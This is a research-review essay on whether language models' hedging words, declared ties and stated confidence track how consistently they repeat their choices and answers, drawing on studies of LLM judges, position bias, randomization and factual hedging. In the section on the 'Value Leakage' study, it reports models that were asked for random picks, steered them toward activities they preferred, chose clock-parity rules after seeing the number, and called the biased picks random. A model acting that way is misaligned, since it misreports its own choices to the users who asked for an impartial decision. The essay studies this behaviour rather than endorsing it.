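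Explaining the verdict first seems to help the two methods agree. When judges answered without an explanation, agreement on Sage's easier questions generally fell. On the harder questions, weaker judges often did much worse, while a few of the best stayed level or improved slightly. However, agreement on the winner is a weak test, because a judge could pass it on every pair even if its gaps had no relation to how consistently it chose.

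A model can state the strength of its preference in dollars, a scale with no upper limit. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether the dollar values models gave to items were consistent with their choices between offers. It found large inconsistencies, which varied with the model and the form of the question. A model's answer about how much more one option is worth may therefore be precise but still predict its choices poorly.

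### Pairs that people rate as close

*Pair Difficulty Matters* deals with something very like the teacher's problem. Part of its material is 200 essays by tenth-grade students about software that detects emotions in faces, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Six small models compared pairs of essays in both orders. The table shows how often each model picked the same essay both times, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings and the quarter with the largest:

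| Judge | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 95% |

All six models were less consistent on the close pairs. The same was true for 200 school reading texts that teachers had compared for difficulty. On these texts, GPT-5.4-mini's consistency rose from 66% on the closest quarter of pairs to 96% on the furthest.

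The reversals were systematic, though. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it had picked whichever text came first 97% of the time on the reading texts, and whichever came second 97% of the time on the essays. The model seems to choose by position when it can't distinguish between two texts, and which position it favors depends on the material.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that reversals on close pairs do little harm to a ranking because they tend to average out over many comparisons. Its results support this. Across the 12 combinations of model and material, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the model reproduced the human ranking, while the correlation for close pairs was 0.25 and not statistically significant. But someone who asks about one pair of essays once has no other comparisons to average out a reversal, so a warning in the model's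 wording would be especially useful if the essays are close.

Some models also appear unstable even when one option is much better than the other. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had four models compare pairs of search results in both orders and counted a tie whenever the verdict reversed. Reversals occurred in between 24% and 45% of pairs. The rate was still nearly one third when the study paired the best passages with unacceptable ones. The models' stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts, so it would not have helped a reader spot the errors.

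In both studies, people decided which pairs were close, and the models' choices tended to be less stable on those pairs. But a model could reverse itself on a close pair and still call one essay "clearly better" each time.

### The test on 490 pairs

One experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* appears to measure calibration directly. For 490 pairs, it asked a judge for the probability that A was better than B. It also read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" when the judge simply chose. It then sorted the pairs into five bands by each kind of probability, and compared the average in each band with the share of pairs that A won:

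| Band | Stated probability | A won | Token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. "A won" almost certainly means that an outside reference favored A, not that the judge picked it. The study read the token probabilities at temperature 1, where a model that answers with only a letter picks A about as often as the token probability indicates. In the top band, the judge would have picked A about 98% of the time, but A won only 61% of the pairs. An outside reference also fits the paper's explanation that the judge is very confident in its choice "even when that choice is wrong".

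In the experiment, stated probabilities were therefore a better guide to which response the reference preferred, though only roughly. The 60–80% band won less often than the 40–60% band, and the average error weights every band equally, however few pairs it contains.

For assessing consistency, the token probabilities are more useful as a stand-in for how often the judge would choose each option. Most of them were above 80% or below 20%, while the stated probabilities were more spread out. On many pairs, then, the judge must have stated a more moderate probability than its token probability. This moderation made its statements closer to the reference but less consistent with its own behavior. The two distributions alone don't show whether the pairs with moderate stated probabilities also had moderate token probabilities, as rank agreement would require.

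Another experiment in the paper compared stated uncertainty with variation between samples. On 500 prompts, the judge gave each response a score with a 95% confidence interval, and also scored it five times. The width of the interval and the spread of the five scores each had a correlation of 0.26 with how much the judge's pick fell short of the best response.

But they seem to have worked for different reasons. When the study sorted the prompts into five groups by each measure, wider intervals went with more errors (a correlation of 0.33), whereas a larger spread went with slightly fewer (−0.22). Five groups are too few to be conclusive, but the opposite signs suggest that the judge's stated uncertainty did not simply reflect how much its scores varied.

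### Rank agreement without calibration

The essay results show how a model's labels could rank pairs correctly and still mislead. Suppose each of the six models called one essay "slightly better" in the closest quarter of pairs and "clearly better" in the furthest quarter. Suppose also that repeating a pair in the same order never changes the verdict. Shaik and colleagues found no changes when they repeated 100 pairs this way, although they had turned off random sampling. A pair's choice frequency is then 100% if the verdict stays the same when the essays are swapped, and 50% if it doesn't.

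On these assumptions, "slightly better" would mean an average choice frequency of 81% for GPT-5.4-mini, 60% for Gemma-3-4B and 89% for Gemma-3-12B. "Clearly better" would mean 92%, 77% and 98%, respectively. Every model would have rank agreement. But a reader who took "slightly better" to mean 60% would be right about Gemma-3-4B, which mostly picks whichever essay comes first, and would underestimate the frequency for Gemma-3-12B by 29 percentage points.

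Whether models use the labels this way is unknown. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities and the task ratings make it plausible that a capable model chooses more consistently when it states a stronger preference. The four small models that Shaik and colleagues tested give much less reason to expect this, because their stated confidence added so little.

It is harder to defend the claim that any of these models is calibrated, and the errors probably don't all run in one direction. Newer judges often pick the same option almost every time, as Ayyagari found with Claude Haiku 4.5. For a model like that, "slightly better" would usually understate how consistently it chooses. "Clearly better" could overstate the consistency of a model whose choice easily changes with the order of the options, and a single conversion from words to percentages can't correct both errors.

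Readers could also learn little about any one pair from rank agreement. Even in the closest quarter of the essay pairs, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same essay in both orders 62% of the time. If it called one essay "slightly better" in each of those pairs, a teacher who read the phrase as a warning that the verdict might change would be wrong more often than right.

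## When a model calls two options equal, does it pick each about half the time?

If a model rates two essays as equally good and then has to choose one, we would naturally expect it to pick each about half the time. A tie seems to correspond to a particular percentage, unlike "slightly better", because 50% is the only frequency that favors neither essay. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, rely on this prediction when they test whether models' choices behave like stable preferences. In their view, an indifferent model with no bias toward the first option should give each option's label half the probability.

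An indifferent model can break ties with a fixed rule, such as always taking the first option. Swapping the order of the options reveals this rule. But a model that calls two essays equal and always picks the shorter one would choose the same essay 20 times out of 20 in both orders, which looks like a strong preference.

### Fixed rules instead of coin tosses

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, a two-player game in which each player chooses one of two options at the same time. One player earns more if the choices match, and the other if they differ. In the simplest version, both options are equally good for a player who can't predict the opponent. When the models reasoned first and played the matching role, Google's Gemma 4 31B picked whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 trials. The other five did so at least 96% of the time.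 The models still chose each option about half the time overall, but only because Foster listed each one first equally often.

Some of these choices may have been guesses that the opponent would also take the first option, since the opponent's options appeared in the corresponding order. That doesn't explain the choices of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which also picked the first option 95.5% of the time in the role where matching earns less.

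Foster also let the models request random numbers. Gemma 4 requested them in 98% of its decisions in the simplest version of the game, but in only 7% when Foster raised one of the prizes. So Gemma 4 probably treated the options as interchangeable when the prizes were equal, and took the first one because it had no other way to break the tie.

A model that breaks ties by a fixed rule can mislead researchers who infer preferences from its forced choices. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that in 905 of the 929 even splits from one Qwen judge at temperature zero, every vote went to whichever candidate came first. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates people who are undecided but have to choose. If they toss a coin, the estimates of their priorities are unbiased. If they fall back on their most important priority that favors one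 option, the estimates are distorted in a way that reflects that rule. The same kind of distortion could affect utilities fitted to a model's forced choices.

If a model calls two options equal, its choice between them shouldn't depend on anything irrelevant, and this can be tested. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this instead of an even split. The researchers had models answer as simulated users, some of whom liked risk and some of whom avoided it. One question offered a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. When the prompt said that the user had no leaning on color, the model could pick tangerine 50% or 90% of the time, as long as the rate was the same for both kinds of user. The researchers compared the rates separately for each order of the options, so always picking the first option didn't count as a failure.

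When the prompt gave the user no preference, the probability of a choice still moved by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases across five open models. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, at most 3.6% of cases moved that much. Asked directly, the models correctly reported that the user had no preference. The experiment therefore shows that a model can report indifference accurately and still make choices that don't reflect it. It doesn't show that a model misreports its own preferences, because the indifference came from the prompt.

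### "Equal" and "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* measured how often 24 models decline to pick a side. The models compared every pair of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in five wordings. They could give one value priority, call the two equal, or say that it depended or that they couldn't decide. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral, meaning "equal" or "depends".

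Of the neutral answers, only "equal" predicts an even split. Someone who says that the choice between privacy and security depends on the situation may choose the same way every time once she hears the details. Some models, such as Qwen-3-8B, gave mostly "depends" answers, so their neutral share greatly overstates how often they called the options equal.

The direct test would be to make a model choose between options it had called equal and count its picks. *Mind the Gap* instead drops the neutral answers, ranks the values using the rest, and compares this ranking with the one implied by the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in every comparison of values, and about 0.7 when it could answer neutrally. Forced answers on the neutral pairs seem to have been mostly noise, at least for predicting the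 model's other choices. But they may not have been evenly split, because the experiment ran at temperature zero, where a model with no preference can give the same arbitrary answer every time.

When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time. This left few decisive choices to compare, so the correlation fell to around zero or below.

Philosophers use small improvements to distinguish equality from indecision. If two essays are exactly equal, correcting a spelling mistake in essay B should make B better, and the model should then pick B. But if the model can't compare the essays because A is better argued and B is better written, correcting one word shouldn't be enough to decide its choice. The teacher could run this test on any pair that a model calls equal.

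Models also seem poor at recognizing when a comparison has no definite answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a set of preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items that those preferences left incomparable. The models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. So a model that names a winner may have overlooked the possibility of a tie or indecision.

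#### How wording changes the number of ties

A model may also call a pair equal under one wording and name a winner under another. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested three versions of a prompt on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as tied. All three versions let the model answer A, B or "the same". Gemini 2.5 Flash called 12.4% of comparisons tied with one version and 37.6% with another. DeepSeek-V3.1 varied less, from 28.9% to 32.6%. Ties collected with only one wording may therefore reflect that wording as much as the model.

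Dadkhahi and colleagues also ran the translation pairs with no tie allowed, which gives a rough idea of where declared ties go under forced choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders:

| Verdicts | First translation | Second translation | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie not allowed | 385 | 287 | – |
| Tie allowed | 220 | 199 | 253 |

Gemini called 253 comparisons tied when ties were allowed. If its other verdicts stayed the same when they weren't, it picked the first translation in 165 of those comparisons (about 65%) and the second in 88. A lean toward whichever translation is shown first largely cancels out over both orders, so each translation would get close to half the picks.

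Offering a tie can also change a model's other verdicts. When Qwen3-Next 80B had to choose between two translations, it picked the one shown second 363 times and the one shown first 309 times. When it could call a tie, it did so only 32 times, but its lean almost disappeared, with 318 picks for the second translation and 322 for the first. Since picks for the first translation rose, some verdicts must have switched from the second to the first.

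### When a model can't split its choices on request

Suppose a model calls two essays equal and then picks essay A 17 times out of 20. This result is evidence against the stated tie only if the model could have split its picks evenly.

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested models with questions about chance. In one, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with its color. The chance of red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it a probability of 99.7%. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first color, whatever the numbers. The models were further from the correct probabilities, on average, than a baseline that assigned probabilities at random. Lovering and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions tends to concentrate the probabilities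 too much.

*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where Lovering works, tested each of several later models on 10,000 new examples. None did better than GPT-4o. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the first color listed.

One could defend GPT-5.2's answer, since red is the better guess if the task is to name the likelier color. Foster's second experiment removes this ambiguity. It told each model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter with the remaining probability, with no opponent and no prizes. These are the results when both probabilities were one half:

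| Model | Answered | Picked the letter named in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | immediately | 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | immediately | 75.2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | immediately | 81.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | after reasoning | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | after reasoning | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | after reasoning | 51% |

Gemini favored the second option in the list by about two to one, so its overall 51% doesn't show that it chose evenly. It picked the named letter 35% of the time when that letter came first and 67% when it came second.

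The models did even worse with unequal probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter, whether its probability was 67% or 99%, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 trials. So even if a model correctly judged that it should split its choices 60–40 between two options, it might still pick the same one every time.

With a random-number tool, all six models came close to the probabilities they were given. Claude Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what perfect randomization would produce over that many trials.

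Letting the models see their previous choices also brought five of the six to between 49% and 55% when the instruction was to split evenly. They did this by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in only about a quarter of sequences. If the teacher repeats her question within one conversation, she may therefore get an even split that new conversations wouldn't produce.

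After declaring a tie, the model picked essay A 17 times out of 20, which is similar to what GPT-6 Luna did when told to split evenly. As a control, the teacher needs to show the model the same two essays in the same format and tell it to pick each with a probability of one half. If it still picks A about 85% of the time, she can infer little from its earlier choices about whether it preferred A. If it splits evenly, the earlier choices probably reflect a preference or a fixed rule.

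### "Random" picks that follow preferences

If a model calls two options equal but picks one more often, which one it favors can also help show whether its description was false or it can't randomize. A model that only has trouble randomizing might favor the first option or a particular letter, but there's no obvious reason for it to favor whatever it rates most highly.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* with 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles. GPT, Gemini and Claude models rated each activity 20 times on a scale from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends asked the model to settle a debate by picking one of two activities "completely at random". Over 10,000 such pairings, Betley and colleagues measured how often the model picked each activity and how closely this followed its ratings.

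Except for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at their maximum reasoning setting, the models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher. GPT-5.5's ratings and picks were strongly correlated (0.82), but a correlation doesn't show how far the picks were from an even split.

Betley and colleagues then gave the models a clock that reported the time to a millionth of a second. A model could have decided in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity. GPT-5.5 checked the clock every time, but the correlation fell only to 0.53, because it often chose the rule after seeing the number. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run, it used the rule that an even number meant the first activity and got Mount Baldy. In another, that rule would have given the nightclub, so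 it used a different rule and got Mount Baldy again.

The clock supplied the randomness, so an inability to randomize can't explain these results. With a coin-flip tool, where heads naturally means the first option, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14.

The models rarely disclosed that their picks were biased. Betley and colleagues had another model classify summaries of the models' reasoning, then assumed that the most candid summaries belonged to the biased picks. Even under this generous assumption, few of the biased picks were disclosed. The summaries mostly described the pick as random or said that a language model can't be perfectly random but would try. The second statement is true, but a reader would take it to mean that the pick was arbitrary. The answers users would see were less candid than the summaries.

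The activity ratings may reflect what a model considers good for the friends rather than what it prefers. Betley and colleagues found that the two kinds of ratings were highly correlated, so they couldn't rule this out. That would change only the reason for the choice, and since the friends asked for a random pick, calling it random would still be wrong.

None of the models in this experiment called the activities equal, and their ratings suggest that they didn't treat them as equal. The closest equivalent with essays would be a model that writes "it's a toss-up, so I'll just pick A", picks A in most trials whichever essay comes first, and scores A higher in separate conversations. Together, these results would be good evidence that the model preferred A and that "toss-up" was inaccurate.

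### Using tie votes as well as wins

Counting each tie as half a win hides the difference between a steady tie and an even split. Dadkhahi and colleagues developed a way to combine repeated verdicts that keeps the two apart. It starts with two numbers:

$$s=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1},\qquad t=\ln\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}$$

Here $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_0$ are the numbers of votes for A, for B and for a tie, and $n$ is the total. The number $s$ measures the lead of one option over the other, and $t$ rises toward zero as ties become more common. An extension of the Bradley–Terry formula turns them into probabilities for the correct verdict:

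$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z},\qquad P(B)=\frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers fit $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ to a small set of examples with known verdicts, usually 50 to 100. The method then gives the verdict with the smallest expected error, counting a wrong winner as twice as bad as a mistake that involves a tie.

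With the average values fitted for Chinese-to-English translation, the probability of a true tie is 19% when all 12 votes are ties and 5% when the votes split 6–6 between A and B. Both probabilities are low because the human raters' consensus was a tie on only 18% of those pairs. The method still outputs "tie" in both cases because that is the safest answer when A and B are equally likely to be better.

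The same split of votes can count as a win on one task and a tie on another. On the translation task, a 7–5 vote is enough for A to win. On Focus, a task from RewardBench 2 where about half the pairs are tied, the average fitted values make even an 11–1 vote a tie, so A wins only with a 12–0 vote.

The table compares this method with a majority vote over 12 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column shows the accuracy of calling every pair a tie, which follows from the share of tied pairs in each dataset:

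| Task | Majority vote | Full pattern of votes | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 53.9% | 60.7% | 18.3% |
| English–German translation | 46.7% | 51.6% | 23.7% |
| Factuality | 42.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Math | 63.5% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
| Safety | 63.0% | 72.3% | 49.8% |

The gain is largest for factuality but least impressive there, because calling every pair a tie would have achieved most of it. Majority vote called only about 6% of those pairs tied, and the new method mainly corrected for that. On mathematics and safety, the votes clearly add information beyond the share of ties. The comparison still gives the new method an advantage, because it uses examples with known verdicts and majority vote does not. In the RewardBench 2 tasks, which include the last three in the table, a "tie" means only that both responses were acceptable or both unacceptable, so one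 may still have been better.

More votes don't solve the problem with majority voting. On factuality, the accuracy of majority voting fell from 45.0% with 4 votes to 42.4% with 12, while the new method's rose from 53.6% to 56.6%. If a judge calls ties too rarely, more votes only make the majority reflect that bias more reliably.

The average fitted value of $\gamma$ was positive on all eight tasks, so pairs with more tie votes were more likely to be true ties. The same vote counts could show whether tie votes also predict how consistently the judge chooses between A and B. If they do, the remaining votes should be split more evenly on pairs that the judge often calls tied.

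## Do hedging words track how consistently a model repeats a factual answer?

Researchers have compared the hedges in models' factual answers, such as "probably 1961" for a birth year, with the answers the models give when asked the same question repeatedly. These comparisons cover many models and thousands of questions, far more data than anyone has collected on preferences.

This works the same way as the teacher's test, and neither requires the answers to be right. Factual answers also vary more than most of the choices measured so far. Yona and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2024, used PopQA, a question set with many questions about obscure people and works. Even the most consistent of their five models had an average intrinsic confidence of about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of its resampled answers contradicted the original answer.

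When a model gives a person's birth year as "probably 1961", the hedge expresses how certain the model is. There is no gap in quality between 1961 and 1962, so these studies don't show how models use "slightly" to describe a small one. A factual question also has a right answer, and a model might give the same year 20 times out of 20 and still have good grounds for doubting it. "Probably" would then be a fair description of how likely the answer is to be true, but these studies would count it as a mismatch.

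### Telling models to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested two GPT models and three Gemini models, all now out of date. When prompted only for a short, full answer, the models almost never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57 for faithfulness. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. When prompted to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA, the highest score in the study. Adding four examples of suitable answers raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

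Hedging was also only weakly related to consistency. The models hedged some answers that they nearly always repeated, and stated others without hedging even though those answers often changed.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each model and dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Picking the best result afterwards inflates these figures a little, although the exact wording of the instruction made little difference. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as step-by-step instructions or the offer of a reward, added at most about 0.08 to any model's average.

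For 14 of the 16 models, there was no statistically significant correlation across datasets between how certain the model sounded and how consistent its answers were.

Methods meant to match a model's confidence to its accuracy can make its hedging track its consistency less closely. One such method prompts the model to lay out relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. In tests on four models and four datasets, this lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

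### Metacognitive prompting

Liu and colleagues got the best results with prompts that combined examples of hedging phrases with a statement that the model was very good at sensing its own confidence. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple instruction to hedge, while accuracy hardly changed. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

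To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the examples. These are the scores on PopQA, with a range where prompts written by two different models gave different averages:

| Model | Simple instruction | Examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
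| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The models kept about half to nearly four fifths of the improvement without any mention of self-awareness, so much of the benefit came from showing them how to hedge.

The scores may also exaggerate how well the hedges track consistency. A model that sounds exactly half sure in every answer scores 0.75, which is as high as any score in the table. A prompt could therefore raise the score by making a model hedge more, even if it hedged the wrong answers. The annotators' preference doesn't rule this out, since they may have liked more cautious answers.

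More recent models may not score much better. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, say current state-of-the-art models score 0.5 to 0.7, but give no data or source for that range. A model could reach even 0.7 with hedges unrelated to its consistency.

Their paper is mainly an argument about what hedges should mean. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that models could learn to hedge this way even if they can't reliably tell truth from error, because the words only have to match the model's own behavior. That argument applies at least as well to preferences, where there may be no correct answer. They also warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions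 something rare, and so appear to report its uncertainty without detecting it.

### What a phrase means when a particular model uses it

A hedging phrase that misleads most readers can still be useful to someone who knows how the model uses it. Liu and Cohan looked for consistent patterns in how 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used hedging phrases on 11 datasets. They told each model to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence, and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence when it used the phrase, which they call marker internal confidence, and tested whether that average also held for new sentences.

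Within one dataset, the confidence associated with each phrase was fairly stable. A phrase's average confidence differed from the model's confidence in a new sentence by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the new sentences came from a different dataset, the error increased to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points.

One reason is that the same phrase tends to go with more consistent answers on easier tasks. In 7 of the 13 models, the correlation between a phrase's average confidence on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset was above 0.6. "Probably" might mean 90% confidence on easy science questions and 60% on obscure biographies.

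The averages for the phrases were also close together. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean and got values from 0.08 to 0.29. If the mean were 80%, a value of 0.17 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and 0.08 to about 6. Readers separate such phrases much more widely. In a survey the paper cites, the median reader took "about even" to mean 50%, "probably" 70% and "almost certain" 95%.

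Bunching is clearest in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both had a spread of 0.08. Some of the other models had a standard deviation of 14 points or more, which still leaves room for useful differences between phrases. The larger models also tended to have a few distinct clusters within the range, which suggests they use hedges to mark several rough levels of confidence.

A model that repeats nearly every answer will show both low errors and bunching, because all its phrases will average close to 100% and those averages will predict its consistency well whichever phrase it uses. The low errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 points within a dataset and 12 across datasets, therefore don't show that its choice of phrase is informative.

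#### The order of the phrases

Even if the percentages change from task to task, "almost certainly" could still always rank above "possibly". At first sight the models did keep such an order. For 11 of the 13, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But this calculation treated having no hedge as one of the phrases. The table shows what happened in five of the models when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences:

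| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The correlation fell sharply in every model except Qwen3 1.7B. In the other four, much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. Whether a model hedged at all was a more dependable signal than which hedge it used.

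#### "Slightly" and "clearly"

Here is an invented example of the same pattern in preferences. The percentages show how often a model picks the option it named:

| Phrase | Essays | Job offers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 97% | 94% |
| Somewhat better | 90% | 80% |
| Slightly better | 88% | 84% |
| Marginally better | 86% | 82% |

"Clearly better" has the highest frequency for both essays and job offers, so it is some evidence of a consistent choice. The other three phrases have similar frequencies, and their order differs between essays and job offers. "Somewhat better" goes with more consistent choices than "slightly better" for essays, but with less consistent ones for job offers. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4 with all four phrases and −0.5 without "clearly better".

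Someone who had learned from essays how this model uses these words could still treat "clearly" as a sign of a fairly stable choice. They would learn almost nothing from the difference between "somewhat" and "slightly", and they would overestimate how often the model repeats its choices between job offers. If the effect of task difficulty also carried over, the model would repeat its "slightly better" choices more often on any set of pairs it could easily tell apart.

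For preferences, bunching wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because the words may describe only how much the model prefers one option to another. They still wouldn't help predict whether its choice would change.

In the two models that Liu and Cohan plotted, readers' interpretation of a phrase tended to differ most from the model's consistency for the phrases that went with the most consistent answers. If a model repeats its answer 90% of the time when it uses a phrase, readers can overestimate that figure by at most 10 percentage points, so a large error must be an underestimate. This suggests that at least some hedges made the models sound less consistent than they were, as "slightly better" would if a model used it for choices it almost never reversed.

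#### Does metacognitive prompting help here?

Telling the models that they were highly aware of their own confidence made the bunching worse. The spread fell in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested this way, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 in Qwen3 32B. The error within a dataset also rose slightly in all four.

This supports the suspicion that the gains from metacognitive prompting come partly from a change in tone. The prompt can bring a model's average certainty closer to what readers expect while making its individual phrases less distinct. A similar prompt for preferences might stop a model from calling every winner "clearly better", but the teacher would gain little if the model then called every winner "slightly better".

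### Hesitation in written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words, including doubts and corrections, before it answers, so its output contains many more hedges. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these hedges track how consistent the model is. They split each piece of reasoning into steps and scored how decisive each step sounded. To measure a step's stability, they kept the earlier steps fixed, had the model write the continuation 10 more times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

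Decisiveness and stability were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.16 for individual steps and 0.10 for whole pieces of reasoning. The correlations were much higher, at 0.45 and 0.63, when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities instead. They suggest this is because token probabilities reflect the surface wording. The hedges therefore seem to follow something in the model's output, but not whether it would write a compatible step again.

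Keeping the earlier steps fixed makes the comparison possible, but it also removes much of the variation that matters to the teacher, because the reasoning never starts over. Hesitant reasoning could still predict a reversed verdict in a new conversation. Testing that would require generating the whole answer repeatedly from the start.

Gani and colleagues also changed the scoring. They point out that the usual faithfulness score becomes unstable when some of its ten confidence bands are nearly empty. This instability may explain why Liu and colleagues reported some scores far below 0.5, including 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset.

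Training a model to reason can make its answers more hesitant without lowering its internal confidence as much. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while two estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly. For Qwen2.5 7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one confidence estimate rose slightly and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. Neither estimate came from resampling, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' answers became less consistent.

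A teacher who reads "wait, B's evidence may be stronger" in a model's reasoning therefore can't be sure that the verdict could change, because the remark may only reflect a style the model learned in training.

Metacognitive prompting improved accuracy but had almost no effect on the faithfulness of the reasoning, whichever confidence estimate the researchers used. The researchers tested only fairly old open models, and newer systems may respond differently.

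### Asking about the same answer in different words

A model's stated confidence can also change when its answer doesn't. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They asked again with a paraphrase of that question, and also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%.

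Stated confidence moved by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% threshold, which could matter to a developer who checks only answers below 80%.

How often a model gives an answer to the original question doesn't depend on how someone later asks about its confidence. If the model reports 85% under one wording and 75% under another, at most one of these can match that frequency. Some of the difference may come from random sampling rather than the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at its default temperature, and the experiment didn't repeat the identical confidence question to measure how much the reported number varies. DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature zero, so random sampling is a less likely explanation for its shifts.

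The same study shows why a factual hedge is an imperfect indicator of consistency. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times and measured how often the new answers matched the first. A model's stated confidence in its first answer separated right answers from wrong ones much better than this agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 against 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement over three samples is a coarse measure, and each model made fewer than ten errors. But DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three new samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

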